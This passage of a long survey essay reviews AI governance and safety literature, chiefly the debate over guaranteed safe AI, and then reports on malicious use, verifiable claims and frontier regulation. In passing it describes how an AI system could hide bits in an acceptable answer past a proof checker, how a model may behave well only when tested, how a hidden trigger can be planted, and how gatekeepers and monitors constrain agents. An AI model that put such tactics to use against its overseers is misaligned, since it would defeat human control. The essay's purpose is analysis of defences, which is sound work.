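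It is harder to find a problem that fits nowhere in the paper's taxonomy. One possibility is software that helps a small regulator read thousands of safety reports from companies. It meets the paper's definition because it would support the governance of AI. But the regulator would be using it to improve its own work, and the regulator is not one of the four targets. It could perhaps go under operationalization, but only because that category is so broad.

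### How they made the classification

Reuel and colleagues describe in an appendix how they arrived at these categories.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* began with a literature search, which returned nothing. A focus group of five experts then reviewed an early version of the classification, and their feedback led to the addition of targets as a second axis. Sessions with more than 30 researchers and practitioners followed, along with a comparison to earlier taxonomies.

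The empty search is limited evidence of a new field, because a search can easily miss work that goes by another name. Researchers had been working on watermarks, model security and ways to monitor computing power for years, but most of them wouldn't have called it technical AI governance. The later comparison with earlier taxonomies also shows that people had already classified neighbouring subjects. The new part was bringing these separate kinds of work together under one purpose.

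The focus group of five had a large effect for its size. Without the targets it suggested, the paper would have been a list under six headings, with verification of compute as one topic among many under verification. The suggestion looks like a good one, but five other people might have proposed sorting the problems by who has to solve them, or by how soon governments will need the answers, which would have made the paper useful for different things.

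The larger group included many of the paper's own authors. The journal version has 33 authors, so if most of them took part, a group of just over 30 can't have contained many outsiders. It makes sense to have the people who know most about chip security or model evaluation as co-authors, but their approval is a poor test of the classification, because authors are unlikely to conclude that something they helped to build leaves out anything important. Their agreement mainly shows that specialists in the different areas could each find a place for their own work.

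Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a taxonomy like theirs cannot be checked against a ground truth. A biologist who sorts animals by appearance can later compare the result with their DNA, but research problems have no equivalent. Reuel and colleagues treat verification and security as separate capacities because they found the distinction useful.

A classification can still be tested. Two people could sort the same hundred problems separately, and if they often chose different cells, the boundaries would be too vague for a funder to rely on. Someone could also collect problems from papers published after 2024 and count how many don't fit naturally in any cell. Casper's five headings in 2026 all have counterparts in the grid, which is mildly encouraging, but he had worked on the grid, so the match isn't independent evidence.

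The lack of independent checks matters more to someone who uses the grid as a map of the field, for example to conclude that a funding programme has covered everything it should. A reader who only wants a research topic can ignore the problem, because a question can be good even if the table is badly designed.

### Taking no position

Reuel and colleagues decline to judge whether governance proposals are desirable, so they can ask how to verify a chip's location without deciding whether the United States should restrict exports to China. Supporters and opponents of the restrictions should get the same answer about whether a location check can be fooled, and both would benefit from knowing the answer before the government pays for such a check.

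The decision also makes a large collaboration easier. Thirty-three people from universities, companies and policy institutes would probably have struggled to agree on export controls, even though the endorsement clause commits only the two lead authors to the whole text.

A long list of technical problems may encourage people to think that social and political questions have technical answers too, a belief critics call techno-solutionism. A regulator with a good method for counting calculations may focus on the count and pay less attention to how a model affects the people who use it. Money and talent can also go to technical problems, because a researcher can finish a project on watermarks in a year, while a dispute over who should control powerful companies may never end. Raji and Dobbe's case studies of the Uber and Tesla crashes show how much a purely technical account of a failure can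 leave out.

Reuel and colleagues anticipated the charge of techno-solutionism. In a July 2024 talk on the paper, Bucknall said that they were not advocating it and that they saw technical work "strictly in service of" sociotechnical, political and other solutions. In their written summary, they say more bluntly that a purely techno-solutionist approach to governance is unlikely to succeed, and that technical AI governance is only one component of a larger portfolio.

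This fairly describes what they intend, and it is consistent with the paper's definition, which excludes tools with no governance purpose. But it does little to stop readers from misusing the list. Most will go straight to the cell that matches their expertise, where they will find a series of technical problems and may never see the caveat. Pairing each technical problem with a political or legal question could reduce the risk. For example, the problem of locating chips could appear with the questions of who would be allowed to see the locations and how an owner could challenge a mistake. This would make the list longer and require authors with different expertise.

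The other objection is that some of the tools could be used for surveillance, a danger that Reuel and colleagues themselves raise. One example comes from the cell where access meets deployment. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice would learn a great deal from records of real conversations, but those records also contain what people have told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A system that let approved researchers search them could also let a security service do so. Similarly, a cloud company that can tell what its customers are computing gains power over all of them, though only a few are training models that worry anyone.

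The design of technical tools could make them less useful to a government that wants to watch its critics. Reuel and colleagues include privacy in their definition of access, and they want infrastructure that gives outsiders "privacy-preserving access to models" for evaluation and auditing. Existing techniques would let a researcher learn how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice without reading any one person's conversation. If they worked well enough, they would help the researcher while giving a security service very little. Saying that technical tools serve political solutions doesn't address the risk of surveillance, because watching critics is a political aim too and the tools would serve it just as well.

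Privacy of this kind still depends on whoever runs the system, because a government that can order a company to install a privacy-preserving tool can often order it to install one that doesn't protect privacy. Making good oversight possible with little intrusion would remove one excuse for intrusive methods, but laws and courts would still have to limit the use of those methods.

### Whether a list can be neutral

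These objections raise doubts about whether Reuel and colleagues can avoid taking sides. They don't endorse any proposal, but they have to choose which problems to include, and a technical tool only counts as missing if somebody wants to use it. Governments and researchers had already discussed export controls, compute thresholds, audits and watermarks, so the gaps in those proposals were easy to see. Somebody who thought the main danger from AI was the power it gives governments would have noticed other gaps, such as the lack of a way for citizens to check what the police do with it.

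How much this matters depends on which of the three uses a question has. Research that identifies problems or informs decisions can count against a policy as easily as for it. If research showed that location checks were easy to fool, the case for relying on them would collapse, which would help opponents of export controls. Research that enhances governance options, when it succeeds, makes a particular policy cheaper or more practical. An official who could verify every chip's location for a few cents a month would find it much easier to argue for restricting where chips may go. The engineer who made that possible would have helped supporters of the restrictions, even if the engineer had no opinion on them.

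Many of the questions on verification and security are of this latter kind. They are still legitimate, since all research on enforcement has the same feature, and people who oppose a rule can still prefer a reliable method of enforcing it to one that punishes the innocent. But the paper is neutral only in a limited sense. A reader can work on any of its questions without accepting the policy behind it, but the selection as a whole favours a world in which somebody governs AI fairly actively. The authors openly want that world to have better tools, and in the accompanying policy brief they ask for money to build them.

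## How Towards Guaranteed Safe AI argues for one approach

*Foundational Challenges* and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cover many ways of making AI safer or easier to govern without choosing one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues argue for a single approach. They want developers of safety-critical AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which means showing quantitatively, with high confidence, that a system is safe. They believe tests alone can't provide this confidence but that mathematical guarantees could.

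*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't claim to have invented the approach, and it traces the three-part design back to a problem-solving program published in 1961. Several of its authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, already had research programmes along these lines. David Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British funder behind the Safeguarded AI programme. The paper added a common name, a definition and a way to compare the different versions.

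### The definition

Under Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces evidence that others can audit.

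The specification should encode how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative assurance. This can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, but a proven limit on the probability of harm also counts, as does a proof that an estimate of that probability would become correct with unlimited computing time. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should if possible allow for too many outcomes rather than too few.

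An appendix puts this formally. Let *S* be the possible states of the world, *A* the system's possible actions and *O* its possible observations.

- The AI system is a policy, π, which turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action.
- The world model is a function *m*: *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)). For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
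- The safety specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- The verifier, *V*, computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*) and returns a range of values.

The system is guaranteed safe if *V*(π, *m*) lies in some permissible set. For example, ψ(π, *m*) might be the probability that a delivery robot completes a year without injuring anyone, and regulators might require at least 0.999. The robot qualifies if the verifier returns the range 0.9995 to 1, but not if it returns 0.99 to 1, even though the true probability could well be high enough.

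The world model gives a set of distributions because the modellers may not know the odds of each outcome, which is called Knightian uncertainty. For example, if engineers can say only that the chance of ice on a road is between 5% and 20%, the model can include that range, and a cautious verifier will use the worst case.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cap the specification at 1 so that a system can satisfy it completely and have nothing further to optimise. A system told to make patients as healthy as possible always has room for one more intervention, whereas one told to keep infections below 1% can fully meet its goal.

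The formal version does not require *m* to resemble the real world, so a flawless proof about an imaginary world would satisfy it. The plain-language definition is better because it requires the model to cover all the relevant effects, but no theorem can establish that a model does. Much of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI concerns this gap.

### Weak and strong versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives a selection, with level numbers in brackets.

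| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect (1) | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proven consistent with the laws of physics (4) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise (3) | Everything humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
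| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states (5) | A proven limit on the probability of failure (9) |

Engineers can write a world model by hand where they know or control the environment, as they have for aircraft controllers. Writing one by hand may be impossible for a system that deals with the world economy or with human users. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, or that a system could learn them from data. Learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. One remedy is to keep many theories that fit the data, weighted by their plausibility, instead of a single best guess. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so researchers are working on approximations. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.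 This can work for an engineered component such as a sensor, but not for a prediction about society.

The lower levels of the verifier scale all consist of some kind of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee requires level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. This is stricter than their own definition, which also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing time. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, speaking only for herself, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that with such guarantees users can't trust the estimate at any given moment, though it becomes more trustworthy with more computation.

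### A DNA synthesiser from end to end

The paper's eight examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One concerns machines that make DNA and similar molecules to order. These machines are useful in medicine but could also help somebody build a pathogen.

The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that are good for human health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The AI system is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

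None of the eight examples has a separate entry for the verifier. Here the agent does the verifying, which is odd for an approach meant to avoid having to trust the AI. Presumably the agent would supply a proof with each sequence, and a simpler program would check the proof before the machine started work.

The world model is the hardest part. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, criticised an earlier proposal of this kind by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. He said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

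Ammann answers that a guarantee doesn't require predicting how ill someone will become. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair would let the virus in. They would need to simulate only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair did, the virus would be safe. The method would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann says her wider plan for using it is too hard for current capabilities. The method also covers less than the specification, because a gene for a toxin can be dangerous without helping anything enter a cell.

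Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He assumes a biosafety board, for example, would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper program would stop the machine from making anything else. The world model then has to describe only the machine and the ways of tampering with it. This seems much more feasible, but the board still has to know which sequences are safe, and a scientist with a new sequence has to wait for approval. Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe, but the example in the 2024 paper describes something very like one.

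Both replies make the proof easier by narrowing its scope. Ammann's proof would cover one route to harm, while Omohundro's would cover compliance with a list and leave the biology to human experts.

### The case against relying on tests

Testers can find examples of dangerous behaviour, but finding none doesn't tell them how much remains. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. In an extreme case, somebody could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and detecting it would be about as hard as breaking a secret code.

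Tests can sometimes produce a numerical estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, Dalrymple and colleagues say, the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The word "probably" is needed because a car that averages one failure per million miles could still pass the test. If failures happen independently at an average rate of λ per million miles, the chance of having none in a million miles is e^(−λ), which is 37% when λ = 1. The chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3, so a million miles without a failure supports, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of about three failures per million miles.

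Lowering the limit to one failure per million miles takes three million miles without a failure. Lowering it to one per billion takes three billion, and a developer who changed the software might have to start again.

These figures also hold only if future driving resembles the tests. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, an example Dalrymple and colleagues take from earlier research. Attackers look for situations the testers missed. An AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case more test miles would not help.

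Engineers often use redundancy to avoid such large tests. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million. But suppose fog causes some of the failures, so that whenever one detector fails, the other has a 10% chance of failing too. They will fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Even a 1% chance raises the rate to one in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the failures must be independent, but this condition is hard for AI to meet. Two models that learned from similar data may well have the same blind spots, and measuring their joint failures directly would again take millions of trials.

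Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence that theory helps. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of civil engineering later brought the figure below 0.4%. However, the engineers achieved this with estimates and safety margins, not formal proofs. Andrew Dickson criticised the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using much the same comparison with structural engineering to argue that models of real objects produce estimates.

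There are other ways to go beyond testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, rely too heavily on what developers observe at deployment. In their view, aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. Their argument supports the criticism of testing, but their remedy is better risk management over a system's whole life, which doesn't require a formal model of the world.

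Dalrymple and colleagues consider another alternative, extracting a readable set of rules from a trained AI system and proving that those rules are safe. They suspect that a world model will often be simpler than the extracted rules, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. They call this an empirical question, however. The argument against testing alone is strong, but it doesn't establish which of these alternatives should replace or supplement the tests.

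### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

A proof, like a test, can fail to show that the risk of disaster is low. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong. If a wrong model always led to disaster, the overall risk would be about 1%, or 10,000 times the proven figure. If a wrong model led to disaster only once in 1,000 cases, the risk would still be about 11 in a million. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would hardly reduce either number, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

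Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem in a footnote. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this lower limit is 99.6% over an hour but only 37% over a million seconds, which is less than 12 days. The true probability may be much higher, but the approach guarantees only the lower limit.

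Dickson thinks the problem is fundamental. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that any guarantee will be about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing computer was free of certain design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the current state of the world, such as the condition of a human body, and that collecting this data is often the hardest part.

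Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees may be true even though it gives no particular temperature. If engineers don't know how some part of the world will behave, they can include everything it might do in the model, and the proof then has to work in every case. Complete data about the starting conditions become less important, because the aim is to show that a variable stays within limits rather than to predict its value.

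This meets the demand for exactness, but a model can be too cautious to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind could be feasible while still ruling anything out. Another commenter asked how one would build such a model of human psychology. If the model allows any reaction to a message, every message could provoke a terrible one, and no system that talks to people can pass. To avoid this, someone has to justify ruling out some reactions.

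Ammann also relies on monitoring. While the system is running, software can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a cautious backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. But the objection shows how much the word "guaranteed" can mislead someone who hasn't read the definition. A monitor helps only if it detects the divergence in time for the backup to act.

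Dalrymple and colleagues make the bolder argument that an AI system could take over from humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems are possible, they say, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a world model that lets an AI system carry out one successful plan may not be accurate enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every plan. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that no human could audit.

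Towards Guaranteed Safe AI argues more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but they are no more likely to be true. Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk that the approach has merely moved the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

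Later assessments have not resolved the disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but says they "remain challenging to construct". Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews research on models that AI systems use to predict the consequences of their actions, and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. An error in an observation, a memory or an evaluation can lead to an unsafe decision and persist when the system updates itself. Many such models are closer to the bottom of the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* than to the top, so the review does not test the strongest versions, but it suggests that a developer can't move up the scale just by making predictions more accurate.

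### Writing down what counts as harm

A verifier can only check what somebody has specified. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing a specification for general-purpose systems is difficult, and they propose a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and a default value represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and a different event would have led to a better one.

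Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about her medicine, and a vague answer leaves her health at 0.6 when a good answer would have brought it to 0.8. The chatbot has harmed her if the default is 0.7, but not if the default is 0.5 because she was already ill when she asked. The definition is precise, but people who disagree about whether she was harmed will disagree about the default. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

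Developers could use something easier to measure as a substitute, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system with a target for reducing complaints might find ways to make complaining harder. Developers could also have an AI system learn what people want by observing their behaviour. But many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and even unlimited data may not show which set is right.

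Ammann would mostly avoid defining harm in general. For an electrical grid, engineers can specify which conditions to avoid, such as overloaded lines, without settling what people value. She also describes a design with two controllers, an advanced AI system and a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If those steps would leave the backup unable to recover, it takes over immediately.

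The two-controller design is also a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, because the system can keep renewing a short guarantee. But the design works only in situations from which a simple controller can recover. That is plausible for a grid, but less so for an AI system that has already sent persuasive messages to thousands of people.

Ammann thinks the approach suits subjects that scientists understand well and that chaotic processes do not dominate, such as grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. This limit is reasonable, but Towards Guaranteed Safe AI uses ChatGPT as one of its main examples of why testing fails. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates stress closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and current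 or near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. He adds that these are often different advocates, which makes the charge of inconsistency less serious. Still, the strongest argument for the approach and its most feasible uses concern different systems, which matters to readers worried about general-purpose assistants.

### Whether proofs can scale

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully verify large AI models directly. Even the smaller ones have a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. The tools could treat the parameters as ideal real numbers, but computers round them, so the conclusions might not apply to the model that actually runs.

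Omohundro agrees that verifying such models directly is impractical, so he would put a gatekeeper between the model and the world. The model may produce its answer by any method, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification. Checking a proof is usually easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people would have to understand and trust only that short program.

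An AI system might still hide information in an answer that passes the check. If 1,024 timetables for a set of power stations were equally acceptable, the system could convey 10 bits by choosing among them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

Proof-writing has traditionally taken a great deal of expert labour, but Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications until it was so powerful that the help would come too late.

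A later result supports the optimists about proofs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents. A framework is the software that turns a model's output into actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file. They proved that PocketFlow would block every request that broke a stated policy, whatever requests the AI made and in whatever order, so they did not have to prove anything about the AI itself.

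Moon and Varshney first showed that a simplified version of the framework never breaks the policy. They then showed that every step of the real framework corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one. Language models produced the specification and the proofs, and Dafny, an established verification program, checked them. Moon and Varshney also restricted what information the language models could use to derive the safety properties, to guard against specifications that were true but empty.

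The guarantee holds only if all of the agent's effects on the outside world pass through the framework, and it does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware. It also can't establish that the agent is truthful. An agent that can't email outsiders could still persuade an employee to do it. PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, so guaranteeing the same for larger frameworks may be much harder.

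Hatfield-Dodds had earlier dismissed guaranteed safe AI as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. *Containment Verification* partly answers this criticism by showing that AI can write useful safety proofs about software. The objections about modelling people, diseases and economies remain, because Moon and Varshney chose a problem that needs almost no model of the world.

Other researchers have calculated how often a language model will break a rule. The methods that Moon and Varshney cite include BEAVER, which gives proven limits for properties such as whether an output leaks personal information. That would put it near the top of the verifier scale. They also cite C³LLM, which gives confidence intervals for the risk in longer conversations. This is similar to the calculation for the million-mile car, and it likewise applies only to conversations like those the researchers sampled.

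### What a guarantee would cost

Developers who have to prove that their systems are safe will compete with others who don't. Dalrymple and colleagues say the main costs could be spread over time, because a specification and a world model might serve for many AI systems, whereas thorough tests have to be repeated for each new one. Such reuse is plausible for a power grid, where the physics stays the same from one AI system to the next, but less plausible where the surroundings keep changing, because the world model then needs constant updating.

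Hatfield-Dodds doubts that conventional software, however well verified, will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks relying on AI tools that only answer questions is unstable, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and carrying out the answer automatically.

Omohundro says his gatekeepers leave machine learning in place and restrict only what it can do to the world, so they would avoid the loss of performance from replacing it. But they would not stop somebody else from running the same system without one. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will add up to wide coverage. One commenter on her post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be done under such restrictions. That seems the right question, because if the fraction is small, most users will buy unrestricted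 systems unless the law prevents it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on developers above some threshold of risk, so they may be relying on regulation as well as on lower costs.

Guarantees might also make regulation easier, because people can check a proof without trusting its author. Ammann suggests that a company could prove to a rival government that a group of chips had not exceeded an agreed amount of computation. Proving this is one of the problems in the grid by Reuel and colleagues. Dickson replies that somebody would still have to confirm that the machine on site was the one the proof described. Guarantees could therefore reduce the need for trust, but inspectors would still be needed.

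Some of the disagreement is about how much advocates claim. Dickson wrote that most of them believed they could guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that this was unfair to the 2024 paper, because a specification can include a probability of harm and the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. He is right about the definition, but Dickson took his evidence from the earlier paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro do promise that AI systems would be unable to do certain things at all.

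### Open problems on a chosen route

Dalrymple and colleagues describe many unanswered questions, such as how a learned world model can recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation, and how engineers can verify a system piece by piece when nobody can write a specification for some of the pieces. Towards Guaranteed Safe AI is a position paper, so it treats these questions as obstacles to the approach it advocates.

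This affects who has a reason to work on these problems. Anwar and colleagues ask how to measure the safety of language models, and almost anyone who cares about safety would want the answer, whatever solution they favour. But the question of how to model a supply chain cautiously enough for a proof to rely on it matters mainly to people who intend to use such proofs. Somebody who agrees with Dickson that the proofs will fail in the real world has much less reason to spend a doctorate on it.

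A position paper can give its readers more direction than the governance grid does. A guarantee needs all three components, so a funder who accepts the argument can ask which is furthest behind. Judging by Moon and Varshney's result, proof-writing is advancing well, so world models and specifications probably need more work. That ranking is of little use to funders who reject the argument.

Some of the work would be useful even if nobody ever managed to guarantee the safety of a more general AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues point to sensors that reveal tampering, verified remote off-switches and software provably free of certain security flaws. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable, though he says it isn't really an AI safety agenda.

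*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves room for readers who are only partly persuaded. It says that its approach "may be necessary", but it also recommends a portfolio that includes testing and other less demanding methods, and it asks for substantially more attention and resources than the approach was receiving. Ammann later argues more modestly that guaranteed safe AI is worth serious investment and that none of the criticisms she has met show otherwise. A reader can accept this while thinking that the approach will probably fail, if the benefits of success would be large enough. *The Singapore Consensus* requires even less agreement, because it lists guaranteed safety by design as one research priority among many and does not argue that the other approaches are inadequate.

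## How recommendation reports turn analysis into advice

Dalrymple and colleagues mostly want more research on one approach to safety, but recommendation reports often contain other advice as well. Three reports from before 2024 show how researchers moved from describing AI's dangers to giving such advice. Several of their authors later worked on the open-problems papers.

### Malicious uses of AI

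In February 2017 a workshop in Oxford brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published its findings, along with further research, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report covers people who use AI, or attack AI systems, to undermine somebody's security. It includes only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and leaves out indirect threats such as mass unemployment.

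Phishing illustrates their argument. Personalised messages fool a larger share of recipients than identical ones do, but they take work to write. If AI writes them, criminals can send them in bulk. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to have the same effect on other attacks that had required skilled labour, leading to more attackers, more attacks and more targets.

They made four recommendations:

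- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses.
- AI researchers and engineers should let the risk of misuse influence their priorities, and should contact the relevant people when they can foresee harmful applications.
- "Best practices should be identified" in fields with more experience of the problem, such as computer security, and imported into AI.
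- More kinds of stakeholders and experts should take part in the discussion.

The first two recommendations say who should act. The other two don't, so nobody in particular is at fault if nothing happens.

Brundage and colleagues support their forecast with evidence that AI was improving fast. The best systems' accuracy on a standard image-recognition test had risen from about 70% to 98% in roughly five years, compared with 95% for people. They often base their remedies on analogies with other fields. In computer security, people who find a serious flaw often keep it quiet until the developer can fix it, so perhaps AI researchers should delay publishing some of their findings. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can patch a program during the delay, but it is less clear what anyone could do in a few months about a new technique for faking voices.

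### Ten ways to check what developers claim

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company was following its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares this with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technologies behind it, not because the manufacturer says it cares about safety. The report was written to help developers make verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false and that others can check against evidence.

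For each of ten mechanisms, Brundage and colleagues describe a problem, explain how the mechanism might help and make one recommendation.

| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| A coalition of stakeholders | Create a task force to research third-party auditing |
| Organisations developing AI | Run red team exercises, in which people look for flaws as an attacker would |
| AI developers | Try out rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws |
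| AI developers | Share more information about incidents |
| Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses |
| Organisations developing AI, and funding bodies | Support research into how AI systems reach their outputs |
| AI developers | Develop, share and use privacy-preserving tools |
| Industry and academia | Develop hardware security features, or agree how best to use existing ones |
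| One or more AI labs | Estimate in great detail the computing power that a single project uses |
| Government funding bodies | Give academics substantially more computing power |

Most of this advice is for developers. The only government bodies in the table are funders, so none of the recommendations would force an unwilling company to do anything. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that being able to check claims would not be enough, and that governments and standards organisations would also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

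The recommendations are also modest. The Partnership on AI, some of whose staff helped write the report, says in *PAI Researchers Co-Author Multistakeholder Report on Verifying Claims for AI Development* that each one is aimed at "researching, piloting, or otherwise extending" a mechanism. This suits the evidence, which is largely precedents from other industries. Brundage and colleagues say they are uncertain which claims are most important to verify. They focused on mechanisms in which they had expertise and for which an April 2019 workshop had identified useful next steps, so a different group might have produced a different set of ten.

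Readers can easily come across the advice without these qualifications. OpenAI, where several of the lead authors worked, reprinted the ten recommendations in *Improving verifiability* and referred readers to the report for the caveats.

### Standards and licences for the most capable models

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote mainly about what governments could do about highly capable, general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The models then in use did not seem to them to have such abilities yet, but they thought regulators should assume the next generation might.

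"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons why frontier AI models would be hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is available, and models spread quickly.

Much of the advice follows from these reasons. Many existing and proposed rules covered particular uses of AI, such as policing. If nobody knows in advance what a model can do or who will use it, such rules will miss some of the danger, so regulators also need to oversee the developer. If a thief can take a model before its release, a check at release may come too late, so regulators may also need powers over how models are developed.

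Anderljung and colleagues recommend three "building blocks": a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They also propose four minimum standards. Developers should assess risks thoroughly, have outside experts examine their models, use the risk assessment to decide whether and how to release a model, and reassess the risk when new information appears.

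Anderljung and colleagues vary their wording with how strongly they recommend each measure. They write that policymakers "should" support standard-setting and that regulators "could" make companies disclose information. They consider licences "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They don't say which agency should regulate AI, and they admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law.

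Anderljung and colleagues use five cases to support their claim that models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, and within a week users had posted it online in breach of Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, though later work suggested that copies made this way fall short of the original. In another case, DeepMind outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 with a model it had developed about seven months after OpenAI's announcement. This case shows that a well-funded rival can catch up, but not that a criminal could. The paper acknowledges that the five cases are not necessarily typical.

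Anderljung and colleagues base their case for licensing on precedents in aviation, power generation, medicines and banking. Developers of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens there must register with the government. These examples show that governments can license risky activities, including research, but not that licences would make AI safer. A drug regulator can require clinical trials, but they wrote that AI still lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. A licence for a frontier model would therefore depend partly on methods that researchers had yet to develop.

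### What advice needs besides an unanswered question

Recommending a licence requires more justification than choosing a research question. A researcher can work on question 49 in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, how to verify the location of AI hardware, as long as nobody has a good answer and somebody would find one useful.

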